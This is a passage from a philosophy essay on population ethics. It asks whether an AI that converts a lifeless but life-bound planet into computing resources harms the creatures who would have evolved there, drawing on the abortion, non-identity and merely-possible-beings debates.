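McMahan thinks that each of us is a mind, which begins only when the brain can support consciousness, so the early fetus produces a person but is never one itself. He concludes in *Killing Embryos for Stem Cell Research* that killing an embryo "merely prevents one of us from existing". People who believe that we are human organisms reject this because they think each of us was once an embryo.

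No such dispute arises about a planet, because planets don't become animals. When creatures evolve on Planet C, the planet will still be there underneath them. As the objector might point out, the planet itself will change from lifeless to inhabited and remain the same planet, just as a prince remains the same person when he becomes king. But a planet, like a house, is not the kind of thing that has welfare, even when it is inhabited.

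McMahan lists three ways a thing's potential could matter: realising it might be good for the thing itself, the result might be good for others or good in itself, or the potential might already give the thing a higher moral status. Nothing can be good for Planet C, because it has no welfare. McMahan thinks it makes little sense to give a thing a higher status now because of something it will never be. That leaves the goodness of the result. The planet would then matter as a means to its creatures' lives, which is the argument without a victim again, and calling the planet's prospects "potential" adds nothing to that argument.

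Potential is a doubtful source of status even when it is identity-preserving. The philosophers Stanley Benn and Joel Feinberg observed that a potential president does not yet have a president's rights. In Feinberg's version, Jimmy Carter at the age of six was a potential president of the United States, but this did not give him even a weak claim to command its army. McMahan adds that a tennis player who could win Wimbledon has no right to the trophy until he wins it. These examples show that potential does not generally confer the rights of the later thing, but it might still confer some, since laws and rules assign offices and trophies, whereas nobody assigns moral status. Carter, however, at least existed and would one day hold a president's rights himself, whereas Planet C will never have the rights of its inhabitants.

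### Stopping life and failing to start it

If the planet matters only as a means to good lives, then other means to good lives matter too. McMahan reasons similarly that, allowing for differences in probability, any reason to preserve an early fetus for the sake of the person it would produce is equally a reason to conceive and a reason against contraception. Critics of arguments from potential often treat this as a refutation, because almost nobody thinks that every egg and sperm should get the chance to produce a person. McMahan says that this criticism fails for a late fetus, which will itself be the person, but has force when the potential is only to produce somebody else. A planet has only this second kind of potential. So if Planet C's potential is a reason to leave it alone, the AI has an equally strong reason to start life on Planet A, assuming it could do so as reliably and with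 as good a result.

The objector may feel that this ignores an obvious difference, because destroying a chance of life seems worse than failing to create one. Tooley (1972), in *Abortion and Infanticide*, tries to show that there is no real difference. He argues against what he calls the potentiality principle, which holds that if some property gives adults a right to life, then any organism that will acquire that property in the normal course of its development already has a right to life.

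Tooley imagines a chemical that, when injected into a newborn kitten, would make it grow into a cat able to think and use language as humans do. Once grown, such a cat would have the same right to life as a human adult. Tooley thinks it would still not be seriously wrong to withhold the injection from an ordinary kitten. He argues that if a kitten were injected by accident, stopping the change before it had acquired any of the relevant abilities would be no worse than never starting it. One may stop the change, he says, with a neutralising chemical or by killing the kitten. If he is right, the kitten's potential gives it no right to life, and the same potential gives a human fetus no right to life either.

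The crucial step in Tooley's argument is his moral symmetry principle. He holds that if a process has only one morally significant outcome and takes little effort to start or stop, there is no moral difference between intentionally stopping it and intentionally not starting it, provided the motives are the same. Suppose Jones wants Smith dead. Tooley sees no significant difference between Jones shooting Smith and Jones seeing that a bomb is about to kill Smith and gladly saying nothing. He thinks that when killing does seem worse than letting die, this is because killers usually have worse motives and because saving someone usually takes more effort than not killing them.

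In a planetary version of the argument, some other wet planet will never produce life by itself, but one capsule of microbes would start a process leading to sentient animals. If the AI does nothing seriously wrong by keeping the capsule on board, then it does nothing seriously wrong by stopping a similar process on Planet C. Many philosophers would reject Tooley's principle, including Philippa Foot, who held that we have stricter duties not to interfere with people than to help them. But a duty not to interfere with people is owed to someone. Jones can wrong Smith by shooting him or by staying silent because Smith exists. Anyone who claims that the AI has a strict duty not to interfere with Planet C has to say to whom the AI owes it, or base it on something other than the creatures' welfare, such as the value of natural processes.

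### What the best defenders of potential can offer

Stone's *Why Potentiality Matters* (1987) defends the moral importance of potential. Russell Blackford rejects this defence in IEET's *The Supposed Rights of the Fetus*, but considers it the most sophisticated one available. Stone concedes that a fetus's present capacities are inferior to those of an adult chicken, and that belonging to the human species seems morally irrelevant. He concludes that any strong claim the fetus has must come from its potential. He defines this narrowly. A fetus has the relevant potential if normal growth would lead to an adult human animal, and the fetus would be that same animal at an earlier stage. The creature's nature, an inner principle it has from the beginning, primarily determines its path to adulthood. In higher animals, Stone identifies this nature with the individual's genes.

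Because the fetus will itself be the adult, it has an interest in growing up and enjoying an adult's conscious life. This lets Stone explain why newborn babies have a strong claim to protection although they have no plans and little or no self-awareness. That is an advantage over Tooley, who holds that an organism must have a concept of itself as a continuing subject to have a right to life, and who accepts that newborns therefore have no such right. Stone can also partly answer the kitten example, since the injected chemical, and not the kitten's own nature, sets it on the path to personhood.

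Blackford replies that potential may not be the only reason to restrict what we do to a fetus, because treating fetuses however we like could have bad social consequences. McMahan accepts that a late fetus has an interest in becoming a person, but denies that we should base our decisions on it. He would count only what the fetus has reason to care about now for its own sake, which is comparatively little because its psychological connections to the later person are so weak. But a newborn's connections to its later life are also weak, so his view would discount a newborn's interests too, and many people will be surer that newborns matter than they are of any theory about why.

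We can see how the debate between Stone and his critics applies to planets without settling it. Stone does not want to condemn contraception, and his definition avoids doing so. A separate sperm and egg have no common nature to guide development, because their chromosomes have not yet combined, and neither will itself be the adult. Planet C has no such nature either. What evolves there will depend on chemistry, starlight, impacts and many accidents, and no inner principle determines a path to any particular adult animal.

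Another well-known argument against abortion has the same limit. Marquis, in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, says that killing an adult is wrong because it takes away the victim's valuable future, and that a typical fetus has a similar future. He avoids the problem about presidents because he does not have to claim that potential people have the rights of people. But his argument does require someone or something that exists and would lose that future. Before conception there are one egg and millions of sperm, and no fact about which possible combination would lose its future. Planet C does not even have eggs and sperm. Grey (1996), in *Possible Persons and the Problems of Posterity*, quotes Stephen Jay Gould's remark that humans exist only because our ancestral line never broke at any of a billion points, and adds that each person's existence is far more fragile. Planet C is certain to produce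 sentient creatures, but nothing there today identifies which ones.

Serious opponents of abortion who argue from the embryo's potential or its valuable future therefore have to distinguish the embryo from the egg and sperm. Whatever distinction they use, a lifeless planet falls in the same group as the egg and sperm, so by their own standards, converting the planet is more like contraception than abortion.

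### From chemistry to the first cell

Suppose Planet C's seas already hold amino acids, fatty bubbles and molecules that make imperfect copies of themselves, and life is on its way. An objector might say that this chemistry has the potential to become a living being, even though the planet itself does not.

Chemistry of this kind would be good evidence that life was likely, which would matter a great deal on Planet B, but it is not a good candidate for a being with a future of its own. A network of reactions spread through a warm sea has no clear boundary, and it is hard to say when one network ends and another begins. The first cell is more promising because it has a boundary, and genes or something like them that guide what it does. There would be doubtful cases in between, such as a copying molecule inside a leaky bubble. Stone expects similar borderline cases among infants with incomplete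 genes, where it may be unclear whether the genes still determine a path of development or have too many gaps to do so.

But the first cell on Planet C will never become an animal. It will divide, and Stone holds that a cell that divides into duplicates ceases to exist, because one thing cannot be two. For this reason he denies that even a human zygote has the potential that matters. He thinks only the organism that exists after the first division, about a day after conception, has this potential, and that organism then grows without splitting. After an enormous number of generations, some of the first cell's descendants will have welfare, but no individual microbe will have grown into an animal.

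A line of descent may last for billions of years, but its members are the ones that feel anything, so the line itself does not bear the identity-preserving potential for welfare. The first thing on Planet C with that potential would be an embryo of the first sentient animals, which on Earth's timetable might arrive billions of years after the first cell. The potential therefore appears too late to protect any lifeless world. By then the AI's own rule of sparse-resource expansion would long since have protected the planet, because it excludes any world with living cells.

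### What "the actual outweighs the potential" can mean

The usual defence of expansion is that actual beings outweigh potential ones. This could mean that potential beings have no claims, that they have weaker claims than actual beings, or that their claims count in proportion to the probability that they will exist. People switch between these positions without noticing, and the arguments about potential support some of them better than others.

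For a lifeless world, the best-supported view is that potential creates no claims. Tooley would say this about anything that does not yet have the relevant mental properties. McMahan's distinction gives a narrower reason, because the planet will never itself become any of the creatures. Stone and Marquis can agree about the planet while disagreeing about the fetus. But these arguments support only the conclusion that the planet's potential gives nobody a claim. They don't refute the view that the creatures have claims of their own, even if they never exist.

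Grey's article helps show how limited the conclusion is. Many people have the intuition that future individuals have a right to a decent environment but no right to life, and Grey argues that this is consistent. If an AI spared Planet C but buried poison there, the creatures who dug it up would have the same complaint as the victims of the buried tank, but they would have had no prior right to be allowed to evolve.

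The idea that potential beings have weaker claims comes mainly from Warren's earlier work. In *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, she grants for the sake of argument that a potential person might have some right to life, but thinks that an actual person's rights always outweigh it. She imagines a space explorer captured by aliens who plan to take his body apart and grow a complete person from each cell, producing hundreds of thousands of people within seconds. Warren thinks it is permissible for him to escape, even if the aliens wanted only a day of his freedom.

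Wilcox (2013), in *A Critique of Mary Anne Warren's On the Moral and Legal Status*, answers that the explorer's cells have only passive potential, since the aliens would have to do all the work, whereas an embryo's potential is active. The case is also hard to use in defense of the AI. The explorer is protecting his own body and freedom, which may be why he can leave no matter how many people would have come from his cells. Planet C is not part of the AI's body, and the AI could go elsewhere. The case also does not show that potential people have weak claims, because the explorer could still leave if they had none. On McMahan's theory, a late fetus could have a weak claim because it exists and has a weak interest in its own future, but nothing on Planet C has even a weak interest of this kind.

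Weighing beings by how likely they are to exist is sensible, but this discount isn't specific to potential beings. It applies equally to animals that may already exist undetected, which would be actual beings. For Planet C the discount is zero, because its creatures are certain to evolve if the AI leaves it alone. Someone who says that the actual outweighs the potential, and means only that less probable beings count for less, has given no reason to convert Planet C.

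The objector must also say what the discount applies to. Tooley notes that even if a thing's potential has no bearing on its rights, it could bear on its value, because what a thing can develop into affects its expected value. He distinguishes rights from value because a world with fewer people might be better, yet this would not make it right to kill some of them. So an objector can multiply the value of the creatures' lives by the probability that they would occur, if lives that never happen are a loss of value at all. An objector who claims that the creatures themselves lose something has to argue directly on their behalf instead of appealing to the planet's potential. Hare argues this way in *Abortion and the Golden Rule* on behalf of people whom abortion or contraception prevents from existing.

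## Whether anyone is harmed by never coming to exist

The third premise of the argument with a victim is that preventing a good life harms the being who would have lived it. If so, an AI that converts Planet C has something like a trillion victims. This version of the argument fails if the premise is false, no matter how sure astronomers are about what would have evolved there. The planet's potential cannot be a victim, so the objector has to claim that the creatures themselves lose something even though they never exist.

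### A welfare level on only one side

Most people think of harm as comparative: an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. If W stands for the welfare in a being's whole life, then

harm to a being = W(if the agent does not act) − W(if the agent acts)

A positive result is a harm and a negative one is a benefit. Suppose, in invented units, that a child who would have had a life worth 50 steps on the broken glass in Parfit's wood and has a life worth 48 instead. The glass has harmed her by 2 units, which is the difference between two possible values of the same child's life.

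Now take one animal that would evolve on Planet C if the AI left it alone. Call her Tavi, and suppose that her life would be worth 40. The first term in the formula is 40. The second is the welfare Tavi has in a history where the AI took the planet apart before any ancestor of hers existed, and there is no such number. Without it, nobody can do the subtraction. (Giving her a name makes it easy to forget that in one of the two histories nobody answers to it.)

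Death does not raise quite the same problem, although a dead animal has no welfare either. If Tavi dies at two instead of ten, we can compare her short life with the longer one she would have had.

Giubilini (2012), in *Abortion and the Argument from Potential*, describes a television advertisement from the 2010 Super Bowl about the quarterback Tim Tebow, whose mother had refused an abortion that doctors advised. The advertisement implied that his absence would have been a great loss to football fans and to Tebow himself. The fans would have been worse off, since they would have existed without him and watched a worse team. People who think Tebow was once an embryo will say that an abortion would have killed him, so a clearer case is one in which his parents never met. The fans would still have missed out on a good quarterback, but it is hard to see how Tebow would have lost anything.

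The British philosopher John Broome turned this difficulty into an argument, which runs as follows for Tavi:

1. Suppose it is better for Tavi to exist than never to exist.
2. Then if she had never existed, that would have been worse for her.
3. But if she had never existed, there would have been no Tavi for anything to be worse for.
4. So it is not better for Tavi to exist than never to exist.

Even if this argument is correct, Tavi's life can be good for her, in the sense that it contains much that she enjoys and little that she suffers from. Broome denies only that it is better for her than never existing.

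The same reasoning applies to miserable lives, where its conclusion is much harder to accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Heyd accepts that creating a child cannot harm it, however bad its life will be, because nobody can compare that life with the child's non-existence. He puts such a choice outside the ordinary categories of right and wrong rather than calling it permissible. Many people would sooner reject Broome's argument than agree that creating someone who will only ever be in agony does that person no harm. They would then need a way to compare existence with non-existence.

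### Giving non-existence a value of zero

The simplest way to compare existing with never existing is to assign a welfare level to never existing. The American philosopher Melinda Roberts has argued that a being has zero welfare in any history where it never exists. It has no properties there, so nothing in that history is good or bad for it, and a sum with no entries is zero. Tavi, whose life would have been worth 40, therefore loses 40 − 0 = 40 by never existing. A being whose life would have been worth −40 gains 40, which is the result Heyd's critics want.

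"Persson's Merely Possible Persons", a 2020 article by Bykvist and Campbell in the journal *Utilitas*, explains a problem with assigning zero welfare to a being that never exists. An object at zero degrees can be compared with warmer and colder ones, but the number seven has no temperature, so it is not colder than a warm bath. Likewise, a life in which the good and bad exactly cancel has zero welfare, and a better life would be an improvement on it for the same subject. A being that never exists seems to have no welfare level, just as the number seven has no temperature. The philosopher Nils Holtug once defined zero value for a being as roughly the absence of anything good or bad for it, but Bykvist and Campbell report that he gave up the definition because of this objection.

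Even if we assign a welfare level of zero to beings who never exist, the objection implies more victims than the objector may want. The AI could spare Planet C in countless slightly different ways. If it nudged one boulder into a river instead of leaving it in place, the animals living there a few hundred million years later would be different individuals. Each way of sparing the planet gives lives to one population and denies them to all the others. If each animal left out loses 40 units by never existing, an AI that spared the planet would have nearly as many victims as one that converted it. The AI could reply, with good reason, that it at least let some animals live, but that reply depends on the total welfare in the outcome rather than on any individual's complaint.

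Roberts herself thinks that a being's loss has no moral weight in a history where that being never exists, so she does not draw the objector's conclusion. On her view, even if the third premise is true, the fourth premise, that such harm counts in the same way as harm to existing beings, is false.

### Persson's merely possible beings

The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson defends the objector's claim more directly. In his 2017 book *Inclusive Ethics*, he argues that never existing is worse for a merely possible being than a good life would be, and he thinks this follows from two premises that nobody can contest:

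1. For a being that has never existed, nothing is either intrinsically good or intrinsically bad.
2. If nothing has any intrinsic value for a being, good or bad, that fact is worse for it than the fact that things go well for it on the whole.

Bykvist and Campbell dispute both premises and think the argument as Persson gives it is also invalid. The second premise compares two facts that cannot both hold. If nothing is good or bad for Tavi, then it is not a fact that things are good for her overall, so the first fact has nothing to be worse than. The conclusion also does not follow, because the second premise is about facts about value, while the conclusion is about never existing, which is a different kind of fact.

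These are partly faults of wording, and Bykvist and Campbell rebuild the argument so that it is valid:

1. Never existing is, on balance, neither good nor bad for a merely possible being.
2. If something is, on balance, neither good nor bad for a being, then it is worse for that being than anything that is good for it on balance.
3. So never existing is worse for a merely possible being than a life that is good for it on balance.

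They report that Persson would accept this version if the second premise were about what "would be" good or bad for a being, since he thinks a state of affairs has value for someone only when it is actual.

The second premise still treats having no value as if it were having neutral value. One of Bykvist and Campbell's examples is the fact that 2 + 2 = 4, which is neither good nor bad for anybody. The premise implies that this fact is worse for you than a pleasant afternoon. It seems more natural to say that the fact has no value for you at all, not even neutral value, and so cannot be compared with the afternoon in this way. Persson could deny that things need a value to be better or worse than each other. But things need a height, weight or temperature to be taller, heavier or hotter than each other, and Bykvist and Campbell find no argument in his book for treating welfare differently.

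The first premise requires that there be merely possible beings for whom things can be neutral. Persson thinks such beings exist, in one sense of "exist", because it is possible that some beings will begin to exist in the future. Bykvist and Campbell answer that it is also possible that the pope will have two children, and this does not seem to show that there are, in any sense, two merely possible children of the pope. Persson's inference would be valid given the Barcan formula, the principle that if it is possible that something has a certain feature, then there is something that possibly has it. Some logicians accept the formula, but many do not, and Persson told Bykvist and Campbell that he was not relying on it.

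Suppose, though, that there are merely possible beings. Bykvist and Campbell then ask how such a being is related to the flesh-and-blood creature that would have existed. Their example is Tommy, a child with an utterly miserable life, but the same problem arises for Tavi. If the AI converts Planet C, the merely possible being that remains is either Tavi herself or something else.

If the merely possible being is Tavi, then the same thing could be either an animal with a location and a heartbeat or something with no location and no effects. Most things do not seem able to vary that much. A number, for example, could not have been an animal. If the merely possible being is something other than Tavi, then even if things go badly for it, they do not go badly for Tavi. In conversation with Bykvist and Campbell, Persson seemed to accept this second answer. He compared merely possible beings to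 properties, which concrete beings "actualise" without being identical to them, but it is odd to feel sorry for a property.

Persson also argues by analogy with an infant born without most of its brain. The infant never becomes conscious, so nothing is intrinsically good or bad for it, yet it seems worse for the infant to exist like that than to have a good conscious life. He thinks a being that never exists is in the same position, since nothing is good or bad for it either. Bykvist and Campbell reply that the infant is a living animal that lacks something, whereas Tavi is not an animal if the AI converts her planet, and at most could have been one. They add that if we are essentially conscious beings, even the infant might not benefit from acquiring a working brain, because the one who benefited would be a new subject who then began to exist. This is similar to McMahan's view that the early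 fetus only produces a person.

None of this proves that Persson's conclusion is false. A philosopher could still hold it if they accept the Barcan formula and think that things can go better or worse for something with no location and no experiences. But the objector needs premise 3 to support the accusation that an AI harms a trillion beings, and it would be strange to base so serious an accusation on one of the most disputed claims in metaphysics.

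### Better for the living, worse for nobody

Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz reject Broome's conclusion without relying on Persson's metaphysics. They think Broome goes wrong in his second step, where he infers from "it is better for Tavi to exist" that "it would have been worse for her if she had not".

On their account, "better for" relates a being to two states of affairs, and the relation can hold only where all three are available. In the history where Tavi lives, all three are available, because we can think about and compare the state in which she never exists, even though it does not obtain. So existing can be better for her than never existing in that history. In the history where the AI converts Planet C, Tavi is missing, so the relation cannot hold and nothing is worse for her.

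Tavi has no welfare level in the other history, so we still need to explain what makes existence better for her. Without assigning her one, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest that one state is better for someone than another if a person who cared about her ought to prefer it for her sake. They imagine a guardian angel whose only concern is its charge's interests. If Tavi has a good life, her angel should prefer that she exists, and if her life is wretched, the angel should wish that she did not.

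Bykvist and Campbell's principle that something can be better for a being only if both alternatives have value for it is also a problem for this account. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can reply that a preference does not obviously require a value for each alternative. But it is unclear whether an angel that preferred Tavi's existence would prefer it for her sake or just because it liked the idea of there being a happy animal.

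Oddly, their account implies that the AI would greatly benefit a trillion creatures by sparing Planet C, but would deny nobody a benefit by converting it. Existence is therefore a benefit on this account, but its absence is not a harm, and premise 3 is false on the most careful of the theories that let us compare existence with non-existence. Giubilini quotes the bioethicist John Harris making much the same claim about abortion. Harris thinks that starting a person's life is good for that person, but that he would have been no worse off if his life had never begun.

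Bykvist and Campbell think we can explain our reasons to create people without comparing existence with nonexistence. They suggest that if an act would result in someone having a good life, that is itself a reason to do it, even though existing is not better for her than not existing. An objector could cite this reason on behalf of Planet C, but failing to act on a reason to bring about something good does not in itself harm anyone. Whether the reason still applies when nobody exists to benefit from it depends on how merely possible beings count, which the theory of harm does not settle.

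### When somebody else exists instead

The comparative account of harm already has trouble with the Risky Policy, because the policy's victims would never have existed under the safer policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, and it also arises for a single child. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another of Parfit's cases, in which a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child and gives it a bad start in life, although its life is worth living. If she had waited several years, she would have had a different child and given that child a better start. Nearly everyone thinks she should have waited, yet her choice seems worse for nobody.

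An AI could produce the same problem without converting a whole planet. Suppose it takes half of Planet C's water and leaves. Animals still evolve there, but the planet is drier and has less food, so their lives are harder than those of the animals that would otherwise have evolved. If the AI had left the water alone, evolution would have taken another course and none of these animals would have been born. On the comparative account, then, taking the water has not harmed them if their lives are worth living, but most of us would still think they had grounds for complaint.

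The girl who does not wait to have a child could have had a better-off one later, so we can say that "her first child" fares worse than "her first child" would have done, although the phrase refers to a different child in each case. Some philosophers think this is enough for a kind of harm. Parfit doubted it, because he could find no familiar moral principle that leads from such a description to the conclusion that the girl acted wrongly. Even if it is enough, the comparison does not work for Planet C when the AI takes everything, because "the inhabitants of Planet C" then refers to no one, unless the AI's computers have minds of their own. If they do, those minds are the inhabitants, and they may be doing very well.

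So an objector who is confident about the girl's case should not assume that the same confidence is justified for conversion. The girl's choice determines which of two possible people will exist, and one of them would be better off than the other. Because conversion determines whether anyone will exist at all, there may be no second life to compare with the first.

### Harm without comparison

Some philosophers respond to the non-identity problem by giving up the idea that harm must be comparative. Seana Shiffrin imagines that someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift to you, and it hits you on the head. You may be much better off overall, but it still seems that the blow harmed you. Elizabeth Harman holds that causing someone to be in a bad state, such as pain, disease, disability or death, is enough for harm, whether or not they are worse off than they would have been. Others hold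 that creating a being harms it if its life falls below some normal level of quality, even if that life is worth living.

These accounts can explain what is wrong with taking half of Planet C's water. The animals there go thirsty, thirst is a bad state, and the AI is responsible for it. The accounts also explain, more easily than Heyd can, why creating a being that will live in agony harms that being.

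Critics object that a surgeon who cuts open a patient's chest to save her life also puts her in a bad state, and it seems important to distinguish this from cutting her open for no purpose. Parfit suspected that if someone is not worse off, calling what happened to them a "harm" may be correct English but morally irrelevant. A defender can answer that pain is bad for whoever feels it, whatever would have happened otherwise, and that even the surgeon has a reason to use anaesthetic.

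This debate does not help the objector to conversion, because a being that never exists is not in any bad state. If the AI converts Tavi's planet, she is not in pain, ill or dead. Adding "never having existed" to Harman's list would not help, since every other item on it is a condition that someone is in.

Accounts based on rights have the same limit. James Woodward describes an airline agent who refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of his race. The plane then crashes and kills everyone on board. The agent wronged Smith, even though the refusal saved his life. This is a good example of wronging someone without making him worse off, but Smith already existed when the agent refused him. David Velleman thinks that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances. If the child is never born, nobody has violated that right.

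If anything, non-comparative accounts count slightly in the AI's favour. If Planet C were left undisturbed, a great many animals there would be hungry, sick or eaten, and on Harman's view these are bad states even for animals whose lives are good overall. The AI would not have caused these states merely by staying away, so it would not have harmed the animals. But if it carried microbes to a sterile world and started the same process there, it might be responsible for a lot of suffering.

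The main views disagree more about preventing happiness than about creating misery:

| View | Does creating a miserable being harm it? | Does preventing a happy being harm it? |
|---|---|---|
| No comparison with non-existence is possible (Heyd) | No | No |
| Non-existence has zero welfare (Roberts) | Yes | Yes, though she gives the loss no moral weight |
| Things can be worse for merely possible beings (Persson) | Yes | Yes |
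| Existence can be better or worse only for those who exist (Arrhenius and Rabinowicz) | Yes | No |
| Harm is a bad state and needs no comparison (Harman) | Yes | No |

### If an AI had converted the early Earth

People who find these arguments too clever may return to the thought of visitors dismantling the young Earth, and imagine that an AI had done this four billion years ago. Ian Crawford raises a similar question about colonisation in *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* but leaves it open. He asks when in the Earth's past, if ever, it would have become unacceptable for an alien civilisation to settle here, given that doing so would probably have prevented our evolution.

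Earth may already have had life four billion years ago. If the last common ancestor of all present life existed 4.2 billion years ago, as Kipping's latest analysis assumes, the seas already held microbes, and an AI that looked carefully would have followed its rule and left. If life began later, the AI would have found a lifeless world and used it. In both cases, humans did not exist yet. The same would be true if the AI had arrived 66 million years ago, during the age of the dinosaurs, or five billion years ago, before the Earth formed, when the AI would have been gathering up a cloud of gas and dust.

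We would have been equally absent whenever colonisation happened, so our absence cannot explain why it would have become wrong at some point. The other beings present do change over time. Dismantling the Earth 66 million years ago would have killed an enormous number of animals that could suffer, and we can object to that without mentioning humans. If our absence did count as a harm to us, converting the cloud would have been as bad for us as converting the young Earth, and lifeless planets with water would not be special.

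Two claims about the early Earth sound nearly the same. The first is that it is good for us that no AI converted it. Almost anyone who enjoys being alive can accept this, and if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, existing can even be better for us than never existing. The second is that it would have been bad for us if an AI had converted the Earth. This claim is about a history in which we never exist, so it can be true only if there is something like Persson's merely possible beings. The alarm people feel when they imagine the conversion is good evidence for the first claim, but the objector needs to establish the second.

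### Hare's golden rule

R. M. Hare tried to derive a moral conclusion from the first claim without relying on the second. He starts with the golden rule, that we should treat others as we want them to treat us. He then changes the tense, since it cannot matter morally whether the treatment is in the past or the future, and moves from what we would wish people to have done to what they actually did. The resulting rule is that we should do to others "what we are glad was done to us".

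Hare applied this rule first to abortion. If we are glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that led to our birth, then, other things being equal, we should not end a pregnancy that will lead to the birth of someone with a life like ours. Hare saw that the rule also applies to conception. We are glad that our parents conceived us, so the rule gives us some reason to have children. He did not think it mattered that the egg and sperm are in different places before conception. He wrote that if he had a duty to open a door that needed two keys, it would make no difference that one key was in the lock and the other in his trousers.

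Hare says that even people who are not glad to have been born would wish, supposing they were going to be glad, that nobody had aborted them. The argument also does not depend on the fetus feeling pain. When he tried to improve it in a later article, Hare (1990) supposed that the abortion happens before the fetus can feel anything, or under anaesthetic.

The argument extends easily to planets. We are glad that nobody converted the young Earth, so, other things being equal, the AI should not convert a planet that will produce creatures who would be glad to exist. This seems to be the objector's best argument, because it starts from an attitude most people have and requires no theory about what non-existence is like.

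### Sher's objection

George Sher replied in 1977 that the golden rule is about how to treat others, so we need to know who counts as an other before we apply it. Nobody thinks we have to do to rocks what we are glad was done to us. If Hare assumes that merely possible people count as others, he has assumed most of what he set out to prove.

To Hare, getting rid of the victim in advance seemed "too easy a way of avoiding crime". If preventing someone's existence could wrong only that person, then doing it would leave no one to be wronged. He thought it would be strange if performing an act could make it impossible for the act to be wrong.

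The remark works best against someone who admits that there is a crime. Burglars cannot excuse themselves by destroying the evidence, because the burglary happened. A defender of the AI can say that converting the planet does not wrong Tavi whether or not the AI goes ahead, so the AI has no blame to escape by going ahead. On this view, even if the AI had left the planet alone and Tavi existed, she would have had no claim to have been born.

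A second reply to Sher is that the rule must cover merely possible beings in some way. Suppose an AI considers creating a million minds in order to torment them, and decides against it because of what it would be doing to them. Its reason concerns minds that, because of its decision, never exist. That seems right, and it is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks merely possible beings can never matter to a decision. But the AI's reason is about how the minds would fare if they existed, while the reason for sparing Planet C would have to be that the creatures ought to exist. One can accept the first kind of reason without the second.

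Hare had further arguments that we can do badly by the unborn. It makes sense to thank our parents for creating us, he argued, so it ought to make sense to say that if they had not created us, they would not have done as well by us as they could. He also thought that if our behaviour halved the size of the next generation, we would have done badly by that generation. It would be odd, then, if we stopped doing badly by it when we behaved even worse and reduced it to nothing.

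The argument from thanks relies on the same inference that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reject. Even if existence benefits the people who exist, it need not follow that never existing would have been a loss to them. As for the puzzle, it is not obvious that we treat a generation badly by halving it. We would if we poisoned the survivors or left them with too few doctors. But if the smaller generation is perfectly healthy and contented, its members may have no complaint, which makes it less surprising that nobody has a complaint when the generation has no members.

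Hare does have a good answer to the common objection that nobody can have duties to the unborn because nobody can identify them. He points out that we can identify the person who would be born if a couple conceived now rather than in five minutes, even though that person does not exist yet. With enough information, we could describe them down to the colour of their hair. Similarly, a sufficiently detailed simulation of Planet C might pick out Tavi, including her stripes and bad temper. But knowing exactly what she would have been like does not make it worse for her that she never existed.

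### What gladness can show

Someone who is glad to exist usually has a life that is good for them, and the objector can use this against anyone who thinks happy lives are worth nothing. It is less clear that gladness is evidence of what other people were obliged to do.

We can be glad of something without thinking that anyone owed it to us or that we must do the same for others. A woman whose neighbour left her a house may be delighted without thinking that he would have wronged her by leaving it to someone else, or that she must now leave houses to strangers. A student may be glad that an examiner overlooked her mistake, but if she becomes an examiner, she shouldn't overlook other students' mistakes. To derive a duty from gladness, Hare needs the further premise that our parents owed it to us to conceive us. Very few people believe this, even among those who are extremely glad to be alive.

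If we are glad to exist, we may also be glad of whatever our existence depended on. Parfit asked how many of us could truthfully claim that we would have been born even if railways and motor cars had never been invented. The asteroid that helped to kill the dinosaurs probably also made room for us. If we should do for others what we are glad happened for us, we might have some reason to send asteroids into planets full of large reptiles, in case more intelligent beings evolve afterwards. Hare would reply that his principle applies only when other things are equal, and he would be right that they are not, since the reptiles would suffer and die. But then the decision depends mostly on those other things, and our gladness gives us very little guidance about what to do.

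Appealing to our gladness that the Earth survived also raises a selection problem, much like the one with life's early start, because everyone who is glad belongs to the history in which it survived. If the AI had converted the Earth into happy minds, those minds would have been just as glad of the conversion. They could then have sincerely used Hare's rule to justify converting other young planets.

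In such conflicts, when we cannot do for everybody what we are glad was done for us, Hare says we should imagine having to be each of those affected in turn, in random order, and choose accordingly. If a pregnant woman can have either this child or a later one who will be much happier, he thinks it can be right to end the pregnancy and have the later child, because one good life and one blank is better than one poor life and one blank. To apply this to Planet C, we would imagine living as Tavi and all her contemporaries, and then as every mind that the AI would have made from their planet. If the minds have better lives, or there are more of them, Hare's argument could support conversion.

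Giubilini thinks Hare's argument is sound only when the same people, or at least the same number of people, will exist whatever we choose, and he denies that abortion is such a choice. Converting Planet C is not one either, unless the AI makes exactly as many minds as it prevents. His examples support the claim that the argument works in those cases better than they support the claim that it fails in all others. Someone who thinks more good lives make a better world will want to keep using the argument. But their case rests on a claim about which worlds are better, and it would be just as strong without the golden rule or any mention of what Tavi has lost.

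## Whether merely possible beings count morally

Even if Persson is right that Tavi loses something when the AI converts the planet where she would have evolved, the argument with a victim still needs its fourth premise, that her loss counts morally the way harm to existing beings does. Many philosophers would reject this premise because they think only some beings' interests bear on what an agent ought to do, and their criteria exclude Tavi's, at least if the conversion goes ahead.

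The issue also matters to people who doubt that Tavi could lose anything. Bykvist and Campbell suggest that the goodness of a life is a reason to bring it about. If they are right, an objector needs to know whether that reason still counts when the AI ignores it and nobody ever lives the life. The same question arises about misery, where it is much harder to believe that merely possible beings don't matter.

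### Four restrictions on whose interests count

Presentism is the view that only beings who exist now count. It excludes Tavi, but it also excludes everyone the buried tank of poison will injure in 500 years, since none of them exists today. Anyone who agrees with Parfit about the broken glass in the wood will therefore reject presentism.

Actualism counts everyone who actually exists at some time, so it includes the tank's victims and excludes merely possible beings. The American philosopher W. V. Quine held this view, for reasons quoted in *The Need for Merely Possible People* (Gustafsson, 2024). He wanted a principle that would favour limiting the population while still protecting the environment for later generations, and respecting the interests of those future people who will actually exist seemed to do both. He also objected, on grounds unrelated to ethics, to treating unrealised possibilities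 as if they were things. Josh Parsons and Daniel Cohen have since defended their own actualist views.

Cohen (2019), in *An Actualist Explanation of the Procreation Asymmetry*, points out that "actual" has to mean actual in the agent's own world. Otherwise, Sherlock Holmes would have to ignore Watson, who doesn't exist in our world, and try to help Tom Cruise, who doesn't exist in Holmes's.

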